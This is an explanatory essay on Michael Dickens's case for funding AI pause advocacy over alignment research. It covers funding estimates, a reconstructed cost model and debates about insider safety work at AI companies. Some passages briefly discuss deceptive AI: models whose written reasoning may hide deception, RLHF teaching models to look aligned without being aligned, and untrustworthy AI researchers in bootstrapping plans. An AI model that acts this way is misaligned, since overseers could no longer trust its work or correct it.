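# Michael Dickens's case for funding AI pause advocacy over technical safety work

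## What Dickens set out to decide

Michael Dickens is an independent researcher who writes about how donors can do the most good with their money. He used to be a software developer at the consumer lending company Affirm, and for years he wrote mainly about investment strategy for altruistic donors. He claims no expertise in AI and has no background in policy. Since November 2024 he has argued that donors who worry about AI causing human extinction should fund policy work rather than technical safety research, which studies how to make AI systems themselves safe. Within policy work, he most favors campaigns for a pause, a government-enforced halt to developing more powerful AI until someone can show that it is safe.

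Dickens publishes these arguments on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out which ways of helping others achieve the most. Its users often say in public where they gave and why. When Tremlett (2025), in *Where did you donate this year?*, asked them to report their giving, one user listed just under $120,000 and the percentages that went to global health, basic science, climate groups and arms control. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) explains its writer's decision to stop paying into retirement accounts to have more to give now. According to *Donation election 2025 winners* (2025), the 314 voters in the Forum's yearly Donation Election put an animal welfare fund, a shrimp welfare charity and a malaria charity at the top, so AI policy was not the default choice for Dickens's readers. But a commenter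 under his 2025 post reported giving almost $30,000 over the past year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations, and said his posts had inspired a large part of those donations.

### Three donation posts and a report

Dickens posted the first of the main texts, *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, on 19 November 2024. In it he said he had changed his mind about which causes matter most, gave his reasons, and reviewed the organisations he might support.

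Dickens published his longest piece on this question in September 2025. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, had commissioned a broad survey of the AI safety field to find neglected projects. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of interest and identified 77 organisations, but he narrowed the survey to two subjects, advocacy about extinction risk from AI and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. He spent three months on them, and wrote that he had spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. Rethink Priorities prepared the executive summary, but the views in the report are Dickens's own.

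Dickens then returned to his own giving in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, published in his newsletter, *Philosophical Multicore*, on 22 November 2025. His priorities had mostly stayed the same, so he described what had changed and reviewed a shorter list of groups. He sent subscribers *Where I Am Donating in 2026* on 17 November 2026. He opens it by saying that he had spent 200 hours on the decision the year before and did not want to do so again.

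### From animals to AI policy

Dickens reached AI policy through a series of choices between causes, and in 2024 he attached a credence (the probability he assigned to a claim) to most of them. He had worried for more than a decade about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. But he had never given money directly to reduce it, because he disliked the cause. Animal suffering today is so vast that prioritizing anything else felt irresponsible to him. He also distrusted people who cared about existential risk and ignored animals, and he found talk of "human extinction" distasteful when it left out other sentient creatures. So he had funded research on the long-term interests of animals. Later he funded global priorities research, the academic study of which causes deserve priority, and so avoided the question by paying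 others to think about it. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* he concluded that he had been "stupidly letting my emotional distaste toward x-risk sway my decision-making".

Dickens still held the beliefs behind the distaste. He was 90% confident that animal welfare today matters far more in total than human welfare, and 99% confident that work on the far future of animals gets far less attention than work on human extinction. But he reasoned that if developers build a friendly AI, animals will probably turn out all right too. On that basis, he was 75% confident that additional work on existential risk does more good than additional work for animals when both have equal funding, and 65% confident that this still holds at the funding levels of the time.

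By November 2025 he was less sure of this. He wrote that if there is an 80% chance that an AI which serves human wishes will also be good for animals, there is still a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on preventing that outcome gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets, so a dollar there might go further. He kept his own donations on extinction risk because the projects he liked there were perhaps even more neglected, and because a pause would also give the animal work more time.

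Dickens rejected global priorities research more narrowly, at 70%. He thought nobody can fully align an AI, that is, make it pursue goals that are good for people, without first solving some deep problems in ethics, but that if nobody aligns it, humanity will die before solving them. He chose existential risk because a mostly friendly AI might still let people solve the remaining problems later, and he saw almost no chance of solving them all before human-level AI arrives, however much money went into the research.

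Dickens explained only briefly why he ranks AI above other existential risks, since his reasons are the same as those of most people who share the view. He was 98% confident that natural risks are less worrying than human-caused ones, 95% that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, 90% that climate change is not a serious existential threat, and 85% that nuclear war is a smaller extinction risk than AI. He did not write for readers who think AI poses little danger, and in the 2025 report he listed the danger of extinction from misaligned AI among his premises.

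Dickens's critics mostly contest his next choice, policy over technical research. He was 80% confident in it in 2024, though he had earlier been even more pessimistic about policy than about research. He did not see how researchers would solve alignment before the arrival of superintelligent AI, which would far outperform humans at every task. The remaining hopes were that such AI proves much harder to build than it looks, or that alignment proves easy, and donations can't make either more likely. Meanwhile, he was surprised that worry about extinction from AI had become almost mainstream, and that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had drawn wide support and passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. He also included a rough numerical model, which he built after making the decision. Dickens also holds that working inside or alongside AI companies to make them safer has mostly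 failed, but a person could accept that claim without favoring policy over research, or the reverse.

Dickens's main reason for favouring advocacy changed. In 2024 he stressed that research would probably fail. In the 2025 report he said he had favoured advocacy primarily because it was much more neglected, and because people with more expertise were already looking for underfunded research ideas. New funding for advocacy would weaken the argument from neglect, but not the argument that research will probably fail. The point about expertise is a reason for Dickens to look elsewhere, but not for a donor who understands alignment research.

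Within policy, Dickens preferred advocacy to research. Policy research works out which AI rules would be good, and policy advocacy tries to get rules adopted through lobbying, protest, letter-writing or public campaigns. He put no probability on this preference being right. He accepted that both are necessary, but thought people already had some idea of how to regulate AI, while very few were writing bills or arguing for them. Another reason was lack of time. In an ideal world, he wrote, a field of AI policy would spend 10 to 20 years writing reports until a consensus formed, and then campaign for it. His report's executive summary cites forecasts of a 25–75% chance that AI will radically transform society within five to ten years, which would not leave enough time to do that.

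Dickens wants the advocacy to achieve a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until it is proven safe. He also supports weaker rules as steps toward it, such as protecting whistleblowers and monitoring computing power. In 2024 he was 85% comfortable backing a slowdown over advancing AI and safety research side by side. He thinks the best counterargument is that China or a careless company will continue if careful developers stop. He was 90% confident that this argument is wrong, partly because treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons and partly because China was behind and seemed less interested in a race. The second reason is weak support for a long halt, since a country that is behind can catch up while the leader pauses. His reply therefore depends mostly on treaties, and in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he admitted that he had no idea how to bring about global regulation.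 He called a pause a bad plan that was "less bad than anything else I've heard", and put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50%.

Dickens's choices are less likely to all be right than any one of them is. Multiplying his 65%, 70% and 80% gives about 36% if the three judgements are independent, which they probably are not. Dickens did not do this calculation, and a donor needs only the best available option, not better-than-even odds that every judgement is right. Still, the figure shows roughly how much a reader can doubt while using his own numbers.

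### The neglectedness argument

The value of a donation depends on its marginal effect, which is what the next dollar adds to what others already give, rather than on the cause's average results per dollar. The first grants in a field usually go to the best opportunities and later grants to weaker ones, so a cause with little funding, which effective altruists call neglected, has an advantage. Dickens used a simple version of this idea in his argument about animals, where he suggested that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested".

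That rule follows if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. Suppose a cause with total funding *x* produces a benefit of *k* · ln(*x*), where *k* reflects how important the problem is and how effectively money addresses it. The next dollar adds *k*/*x*. If advocacy has a tenth of the funding that research has, a dollar for advocacy does more good unless *k* for research is over ten times as large. This gives a donor a wide margin for error unless advocacy backfires. In that case its *k* is negative, and its lack of funding is no reason to fund it.

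The figures that go into the rule are rough. In the executive summary of his 2025 report, Dickens estimates that "implementation" work (roughly, advocacy and communication that turn safety ideas into law and practice) gets less than 10% as much funding as technical and policy research combined. He bases this on "quick estimates" and shows no calculation. In the body of the report, he writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate the volume of work on each side, but that his sense is that research gets much more. His reasons are that AI companies fund a good deal of safety research while spending their policy money mostly on opposing safety regulation, and that philanthropic funders also give a lot to technical research and less to policy.

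Dickens took his estimate of the gap within policy work from Jason Green-Lowe, who had counted people on LinkedIn and estimated that three worked on AI governance research for every one in governance advocacy. The estimate measures people rather than dollars, and it depends on how job titles are classified, since a lobbyist who also writes reports could be counted in either group. Under the inverse rule, a three-to-one ratio gives advocacy a threefold advantage over policy research, which a modest difference in quality could cancel.

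More recent figures partly support the argument and partly undercut it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. But advocacy has also received money. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that is paying for coverage of AI. The larger change is in election funding. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million in 2025 but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By that October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, judged that the committees backing AI safety had become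 a major funding force. None of these reports compares total funding for research and advocacy, so they don't replace the under-10% estimate. Still, the claim that advocacy is neglected across the whole field was safer in September 2025 than it is now.

It may remain true of the part Dickens cares about most. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and that their work was arguably the most underfunded area given its urgency. Gates founded a grassroots group and co-wrote the piece to appeal for money, so Gates knows the field but has an interest in the claim.

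Gates found the shortage among both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations, two types of US nonprofit. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much it may lobby. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. The distinction matters to Dickens because most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity, which he cannot use to support political groups. He therefore treats funding for the two types as separate budgets. Even a large increase in political funding can leave a small 501(c)(3) as short of money as before.

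Far more money may be coming. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger's figure covers all causes, and nobody yet knows how much will reach AI safety. Donors whose fortunes come from AI companies also have a reason to prefer safety research to a campaign that would halt those companies' main work. If they give that way, research will be fully funded first and pause advocacy will stay short of money, much as Dickens described. Funding could also shrink again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked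 how badly a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt the field, and suspected that even the field's older large funders had much of their wealth tied to AI.

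## Does another dollar for alignment research matter?

Dickens accepts that a donor can expect alignment research to fail and still fund it, since even a small chance of preventing extinction may be worth a great deal. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he explained why he thinks the research will probably fail, then built a model to estimate what a marginal donation to it would achieve.

### Why Dickens expects research to fail

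Dickens's pessimism began with experts' disagreement about how to proceed. Some favor "prosaic" alignment, which builds on today's AI techniques, while others think the field needs fundamentally new ideas. Dickens was 70% confident that new ideas were needed, though he had taken only three AI classes at university and got below-average grades in them. He thought that, at best, existing research might lead to a method that could eventually work. For about a decade he had hoped the field would grow as the dangers became more apparent, but by 2024 he had concluded that it wasn't growing fast enough.

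Disagreement among experts is a reason to be unsure, but not a reason to expect failure. Dickens granted in a footnote that some alignment researchers think a solution is fairly close. He imagined one of them writing more than 100,000 words to forecast progress, and an equally informed colleague doing the same but reaching a totally different answer. By September 2025 he was firmer, writing in his report for Rethink Priorities that people understand alignment well enough to say "with decent confidence" that they are nowhere close to solving it.

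In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) argued that work on alignment does not resemble the way engineers solve hard problems. Successful engineering looks like the Apollo program, he wrote, with simulation after simulation and plans for remote possibilities, while alignment work looks to him more like the response to COVID. Cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, and he sees nothing that careful in plans for superintelligent AI. He also accused alignment researchers of basic reasoning errors. For example, some assume that a model is not being deceptive if its written reasoning shows no deception, although nobody knows whether that text reflects what happens inside the network. He concluded that he could not see how the chance of extinction on the current path could be below 25%.

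The post drew praise and some questions, but none of the replies defended a particular research programme. When a reader called it a brilliant summary, Dickens replied that he had made many strong claims and "spent minimal time justifying them". Another reader, Denkenberger, objected that a high probability of "doom" need not mean extinction. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die from one at 11%, and Denkenberger said Christiano's figure for extinction was much lower still. Vasco Grilo asked what period the 25% covered. Dickens said he had short to medium timelines in mind, and that there is a good case for a lower figure if superintelligent AI is 30 years away. He put the chance of extinction at 80% if developers build it with anything like current techniques.

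That estimate is about whether the whole effort will succeed, but a donor needs to know what more money would change. Dickens complained that work on making AI more capable gets over 100 times as much investment as work on making it safe. By his own reasoning about neglected causes, such a small share suggests that good safety research projects lack money, which is a reason to fund them. Advocacy may still be the better choice, but only because it gets even less money.

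### Using AI to align AI

Much of Dickens's pessimism concerns what AI companies plan to do. In April 2025, in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, he described an approach he called alignment bootstrapping. Developers would first build an AI that can do AI research but is too weak to threaten humanity, then use it to try to solve the alignment of more powerful AIs before building them. Dickens found this approach in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in independent plans by Sam Bowman, a safety manager at Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research.

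Dickens guessed that bootstrapping has a greater than 50% chance of killing everyone, even if companies follow these plans as written. If the AI doing the research is smarter than its supervisors, and they don't yet know how to align it, they can't trust its work. The plans include early ideas for checking that work, but Dickens thought their authors were far too confident in those ideas. He cited a test from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, which is to find a method that would let an ordinary person, with AI help, grade graduate-level economics or judge the quality of poetry.

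Dickens also doubted that companies would carry out the plan. Most of their human researchers work on making AI more capable, and he expected companies to divide their AI workers in much the same way. The leading company will have a rival a few months behind it, and can always say that it needs to stay ahead a little longer. Companies might answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that they will change priorities when the danger is near. Dickens said he would find this easier to believe if they were already putting safety first.

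In the most detailed answer, a commenter suggested that the division of labor might not matter much. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce would become more powerful along with the AI, so safety work could keep pace. Safety work might even gain ground, because it is limited more by labor than by computing power and researchers can do much of it as pure theory. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic justifies building frontier systems by arguing that safety researchers need them for experiments. If Anthropic is right, theory alone won't be enough, and alignment work will also need more and more computing power. The original commenter did not claim that bootstrapping would necessarily work, and thought that even a few years' halt at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation.

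In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, Dickens (2025) argued that he could tell alignment bootstrapping was a bad plan without any specific objection to it. Companies face a problem so hard that they don't expect humans to solve it in time, and they propose to solve it with an untried method. He compared them to a NASA trying to reach the moon before the invention of metalworking. Its wooden rockets burn up, but its engineers report good progress because they have switched from maple to oak.

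The analogy assumes that current methods can't be improved enough to be adequate, which is the point in dispute. The argument also applies in part to the plan Dickens prefers, since no government has ever negotiated a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. But a failed campaign for a ban mostly leaves the world as it was, whereas developers who try bootstrapping have to build very capable AI before they learn whether it works.

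Dickens saw a better argument for the plan: if a careful company refuses to proceed this way, a rival will build superintelligent AI by worse means. He thinks this argument is wrong but understandable. He objects that companies' published plans don't admit how risky they are or call for a global halt. In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog that is not a reply to Dickens, the author concedes part of this, writing that a definitive solution could easily take many years and that developers can't count on having that long. The author still expects them to "muddle through" to a likely good outcome. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a more ambitious route, in which developers create AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive and then direct them to solve whatever problems remain. Most of the difficulty is then in creating such agents, and Dickens's worry about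 trusting an unaligned researcher applies in full there.

Even if bootstrapping works, a donation to alignment research today may achieve little. Companies would have an enormous supply of AI labor, so a small grant made years earlier would matter only if it paid for something the AI labor depended on, such as a reliable way to check its results. Dickens made a similar point in a footnote to the 2024 post, where he argued that his donation makes a difference only if alignment is neither easy nor very hard. If it is easy, the field will probably have enough money without him, and if it is very hard, the field will still have too little after he donates.

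### A donation as a tie-breaking vote

Dickens's model turns that footnote into an estimate. He compares preventing extinction to voting. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so it is worth more when the election is likely to be close. Similarly, if solving alignment costs a certain amount, a donation changes the outcome only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of that amount.

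Dickens's median guess was that alignment would cost about $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend only $1 billion, not counting research that he regards as safety in name only. With figures so far apart, a donation would be close to worthless if his uncertainty followed normal distributions (bell curves), which make results far from the average extremely rare. But he was unsure of the cost by a factor of hundreds, so he used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. This leaves a fair chance that the true cost is near what people will spend.

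Using Dickens's "made-up numbers", a donation to policy does about 3 times as much good as a donation to research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio rises above 1,000. Research does more good if the chance of solving alignment without government action is close to 50%.

Dickens had already chosen policy when he built the model. He wrote that if its result had disagreed with his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if he found no reasonable way to make the model fit them. The threefold figure is therefore evidence that his view is consistent with plausible inputs, but not a separate reason to hold it. He did invite readers to enter their own numbers and report their results.

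### Reconstructing the sums

The post gives the model's main inputs and results but not its formula. A simplified reconstruction can test how they fit together. Let *C* be the cost of solving alignment, and hold total spending *S* fixed at $1 billion. The chance that one more dollar is decisive is the probability density of *C* at *S*:

*f*(*S*) = φ(*z*) / (*S* · σ), where *z* = (ln *S* − μ) / σ

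Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln *C*, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. According to a footnote, Dickens's default inputs put the 25th percentile of the cost at $1 billion and the 75th at $1 trillion. That makes σ about 5.12 and *z* about −0.67. A dollar then has about a 6.2 in 100 billion chance of being decisive, and a $10,000 donation has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance.

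Those odds are long, but the default inputs still imply a 25% chance that $1 billion is already enough to solve alignment. Doubling the spending to $2 billion would raise that to about 29.5%, a large gain if the alternative is extinction. So on these inputs research is well worth funding, though policy is a better use of the money.

Dickens's footnote also says that if the lower limit rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, the value of spending on research "drops to ~0". The reconstruction doesn't reproduce this. With quartiles of $10 billion and $1 trillion, the chance per dollar is about 4.7 in 100 billion, only a quarter lower than before. The table also gives results for treating the same limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would mean Dickens is much surer of the cost.

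| Limits on the cost | How the limits are read | Median cost | Chance that a dollar is decisive | Chance that $1 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 25th and 75th percentiles | $32 billion | 6.2 in 100 billion | 25% |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 25th and 75th percentiles | $100 billion | 4.7 in 100 billion | 9% |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 5th and 95th percentiles | $32 billion | 4.9 in 100 billion | 5% |
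| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 5th and 95th percentiles | $100 billion | 0.13 in 100 billion | 0.05% |

On the narrower reading, where the limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles, raising the lower limit cuts the value of a dollar about 39-fold, much closer to what Dickens reported. This reading also fits his remark about even odds. Suppose the median cost falls to $1 billion, the spread stays the same, and the value of policy work falls in proportion to the chance that alignment fails. If the limits are quartiles, policy's threefold advantage over research shrinks to about 1.6-fold and never reverses. If they are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the ratio drops to about 0.4 and research comes out ahead, as Dickens said it would. He may have described the limits as quartiles when his model used them as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

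That still doesn't explain the ratio of over 1,000. The value of research would have to fall more than 330-fold to raise the ratio that far from 3. A 39-fold fall raises it to about 120, and a fall of a quarter raises it to 4. Dickens's model also let total spending vary, but this makes only a modest difference when the limits are quartiles. If spending is also log-normal, with a median of $1 billion and a standard deviation of a factor of about 2.7, raising the lower limit cuts the value of research by about two-fifths.

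The median cost doesn't match either. The default limits imply a median of about $32 billion. The $100 billion that Dickens gave in the text is the median for the tighter limits, under which he said research is worth almost nothing. His stated best guess is therefore more pessimistic about research than the inputs that produced the threefold figure. Until someone explains these gaps, readers have little reason to rely on the ratio of 1,000. The threefold advantage is more believable, but reasonable changes to made-up inputs could erase it.

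The comparison also treats research and policy as rivals, although a pause helps mainly by giving researchers more time. Dickens relied on this when he told Grilo that longer timelines improve the odds of finding better alignment techniques. A successful pause makes the research done during it more valuable, and without any research it only delays the danger. One commenter on the 2024 post asked whether pause campaigners had a plan for using the time. The commenter also argued that AI companies' own alignment work will be decisive, but that is a separate question from what a donation to outside researchers achieves.

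### Objections about the stakes

Other commenters questioned how much anyone gains by preventing an AI catastrophe. Research and policy work are both worth less if the danger is small or the outcome is not so bad.

One commenter asked how low the risk would have to be before Dickens gave to animal welfare again. Dickens roughly estimated a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI causes extinction, which the commenter multiplied to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. The commenter compared this with war deaths, which roughly follow a power law, so larger disasters become rarer at a steady rate. With a tail index of 1.60, the average for war deaths, a disaster has a 10^−1.60 chance, or about 2.5%, of growing ten times as large. If a disaster that kills everyone has a 6% chance, one that kills a tenth as many people should have a chance of 6%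 divided by 10^−1.60, or 239%, which is impossible.

Dickens said that he liked the model but disagreed with it. He argued that power laws often suit a mixture of different kinds of disaster, whereas he expects superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI disaster that kills about 10% of people in the next ten years at around one in a thousand. The impossible result means that his beliefs and the power law can't both be right, but either could be wrong. Wars end when one side gives up or can no longer fight, but an AI able and willing to kill everyone might not stop for either reason.

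The commenter put the chance of extinction within ten years below one in a million. Dickens replied that even someone 99% confident in the power law should get most of their estimate from the remaining 1%. Assigning that 1% to his view adds 0.06 percentage points to the estimate, which is 600 times the commenter's upper limit. An estimate below one in a million therefore requires near certainty that Dickens is wrong about how superintelligent AI behaves.

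Another commenter accepted that AI might kill everyone but doubted that delay would help much, at least for a utilitarian who values happy AIs as much as happy people. Unaligned AIs might be conscious and build a flourishing civilization. If developers wait several decades to make AI safe, billions of people will die of old age in the meantime, including some whom AI-driven medicine could have saved. On these assumptions, the far future is about equally good and a large part of the present generation dies whether or not developers wait, so there is no compelling reason to delay.

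Dickens called this argument better than any of the arguments for speed he considered in his post. But he thought an unaligned AI would more likely create a world with no conscious experience, or with experiences that are not especially good. He said that animals evolved to feel happiness because it was useful to them, and that AI did not evolve. He added that an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of some other goal would have no reason to make itself happy. He admitted that he hadn't examined this view closely, because most AI safety advocates share it. The commenter replied that developers train some AIs by reward, much as animals learn, and that such AIs may come to care about their own experiences, among other things.

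Neither Dickens nor the commenter can settle what it would feel like to be part of an AI civilization, but the argument against delay works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. Elsewhere in the post, Dickens calculates that if the reachable universe stays usable for another billion years, waiting a century gives up about 0.00003% of it. If rushing carries a 30% risk of extinction and an AI civilization would be worth 99% as much as a human one, rushing loses 0.3% of the future's expected value, or 10,000 times as much as waiting. The same arithmetic would favor rushing if AIs were likely to build a slightly better civilization than people would, and the commenter suggested that a utilitarian might prefer digital minds.

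## Does safety work inside AI companies help?

Dickens doubts that safety-minded people inside AI companies will make the difference, for reasons separate from his pessimism about alignment research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he was 80% confident that, on the margin, people do more good by working against AI companies than by working with them. He called his evidence weak and anecdotal, and suggested that a donor with a bigger budget might fund a proper study of the track record.

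Dickens saw a moderately strong political argument for cooperating with AI companies. They have more power than safety advocates, so advocates who make enemies of them will probably lose. He rejected this argument, reasoning that more capable models earn more money and are also more dangerous, so until someone solves alignment, any rule that prevents extinction must cut into profits. He wrote that advocates might lose if they fight the companies, but would definitely lose by letting them choose the rules. The second claim seems too strong, since Dickens himself supports weaker rules as steps toward a ban, and companies may accept some of those.

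### The record at OpenAI and Google

The rest of his case is a list of episodes, mostly from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, for use over four years. According to Dickens, the team's leaders complained a year later that they had never received it, and OpenAI falsely claimed to have meant something else. Much of the team quit, and the company disbanded it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. This is the clearest case on the list, because OpenAI chose the figure itself and the people asking it to keep its promise were senior employees.

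OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. Until then, someone who joined to learn about the dangers from inside might have had to give up a lot of money to talk about them after leaving.

Dickens's example from Google is weaker. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left the company in 2023, and Dickens says this was partly because he felt constrained by self-censorship. But Hinton wrote at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. His departure is evidence that employees speak less freely, but not that his years there made Google more dangerous.

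Open Philanthropy made the most expensive attempt at influence, giving OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and getting a seat on the board. Dickens thinks the seat probably contributed to the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman had tried to remove one board member, Helen Toner, for criticizing the company's approach to safety. He returned within days, and Toner and an ally lost their seats. Dickens thinks Open Philanthropy's attempt came close to working but ended up giving OpenAI $30 million without making it safer.

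The grant is less closely linked to the dismissal than this suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who took the board seat for Open Philanthropy, had left in 2021. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, although Dickens reads the dispute as essentially about safety.

Dickens concluded that in each of these cases, working within the company had made things "definitively worse". The episodes show that insiders failed to get what they wanted and that OpenAI broke a promise to them, but they don't establish that working there made things worse. To judge whether the alignment team did harm, we would need to know what OpenAI would have built without it.

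### Anthropic's founders

Dickens doubted that OpenAI is unusually hard to change, since Google and Meta are larger and should have more inertia. Only Anthropic looked easier to influence, but he saw little left to gain by influencing it. Its founders already worry about extinction, yet by his account they are still racing to build superintelligent AI while admitting that they don't know how to make it safe. He reasoned that if the founders' own concern doesn't slow a company down, an employee who shares that concern is unlikely to do so.

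Anthropic's defenders say that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. Dickens was 90% confident that models about three-quarters as good would serve nearly as well. He was 98% confident that studying other companies' models under an agreement with them would also meet the need, though he admitted that those companies might refuse. He wrote that a company that took the danger seriously would stop development, learn all it could from its current model, and publish a plan for using a stronger one to improve alignment. It would resume only if outside researchers strongly agreed that the plan was reasonable.

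He also accused Anthropic of coming close to lying about whether it would push AI capabilities forward. A commenter on *Habryka's Shortform Feed* urged the company to say whether its newer safety policy had replaced an old one against meaningfully advancing the frontier with a public launch. The commenter praised Anthropic's work in many areas, but said it took credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, without showing that the trust was effective. The commenter therefore wanted it to publish the agreement behind the trust. In a footnote, Dickens called Anthropic the least unethical of the big AI companies as far as he could tell, but thought that builders of such a dangerous technology should meet a much higher standard.

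### A possible success

Dickens offered one possible counterexample. People who had joined OpenAI to promote safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, there. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

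*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

RLHF made chatbots far more useful, but Dickens wasn't sure that it reduces the risk of extinction. He was inclined to say it makes no difference, though he noted that some alignment researchers disagree and know more than he does. He understood Paul Christiano, who more or less invented RLHF, to think that it doesn't solve alignment but that improved versions might. RLHF may also do harm. It rewards answers that people approve of, so a model can learn to look aligned without being aligned, and developers may continue when they should stop. It also makes models less likely to embarrass their makers, and Dickens thought companies might have moved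 more cautiously if the risk of embarrassment had remained.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, rejected RLHF as a counterexample. He argued that without it, OpenAI could not have released its models to the public, won its huge number of users or become so profitable. That is a fair account of how RLHF helped the business, but it doesn't show whether the world would be safer without the method. As long as Dickens doesn't know whether RLHF helped or hurt safety, he can't count it as evidence for either side.

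### Dissent that never comes

Dickens also argued that insiders fail because they put off dissenting until they have more influence. He cited *How Could Vietnam Happen? An Autopsy*, published in 1968 by James Thomson, a former US official. In Dickens's summary, officials who opposed the war kept quiet because they always wanted a slightly more secure position first, so they never used the influence they had. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, says he saw the same thing there. Dickens added an argument from the economist Bryan Caplan about academic tenure, which is supposed to protect dissenters. Caplan argues that dissenters have to act like normal academics for about fifteen years to get tenure, and that by then they have usually stopped dissenting.

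The problem with this theory is that outsiders can't tell patience from cowardice until the decisive moment arrives. Someone who plans to use their influence in a crisis will stay quiet for years, just as Thomson's officials did. The longest reply to Dickens defends roughly this kind of plan.

### Scott Alexander's reply

On 31 December 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that he worried Dickens had chosen only bad examples. He argued that Abraham Lincoln gained power in a federal government that was enforcing slavery, and that abolitionists who refused to run for office would probably have got nowhere. Jimmy Carter won the governorship of Georgia by posing as a racist, then ended segregation there. Alexander also argued that academics change their minds as a profession because someone with unpopular views earns a doctorate and uses the prestige to argue for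 them. He thought that people working within a system had done a significant share of all the good in history.

Those examples don't fully apply to AI companies, because a president or governor has legal authority, while a chief executive can dismiss a safety researcher. And people remember Lincoln because he succeeded, so the sample is as one-sided as Dickens's, and neither list shows how often the strategy works.

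Alexander then asked what would have happened if nobody who cared about alignment had founded an AI company. Chips would still have become cheaper, and someone else would eventually have built what OpenAI built. He guessed that the leaders might be Meta, China's Baidu, and Google without DeepMind. They would be one to five years behind the actual AI companies and much less concerned about alignment. In exchange for those years, the world got alignment teams at most big companies and chief executives who are at least mildly worried. Alexander couldn't say whether this was a good trade, but he didn't understand why others were so sure it wasn't.

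He doubted that anyone would have used the extra years well. He said a fair comparison would have to assume no public discussion of alignment, because such discussion inspired Altman and other founders. His argument depends heavily on that assumption. If people could have discussed alignment publicly without inspiring anyone to start a company, researchers would have had up to five more years to work on it, and Dickens's side of the comparison would look much better.

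Alexander was undecided about working from within. He said his view depended on six questions:

1. How likely is pause activism to work?
2. If it works, does anyone have a plan for the pause?
3. Does campaigning now help a later campaign, or use up support that it will need?
4. How much of the companies' goodwill do activists lose for each percentage point they add to the chance of a useful pause, and would other tactics or bills cost less?
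5. Can one group play "good cop" while another plays "bad cop", or will the most reckless group spoil things for everyone?
6. How much lower is the chance of catastrophe if companies feel friendly toward alignment researchers than if they don't?

Alexander thought most about the last question. He suspected that the outcome would depend on how much work companies put into alignment when AI is improving fastest. Human survival might depend on a meeting at which OpenAI's executives decide whether to give alignment research 10% or 20% of their copies of GPT-6, then a future model. They might choose 20% if they see alignment as something that people they admire care about, and 10% if they associate it with political enemies. Alexander wasn't sure that five bills like SB 1047 would justify making executives associate alignment with their enemies instead of people they admire.

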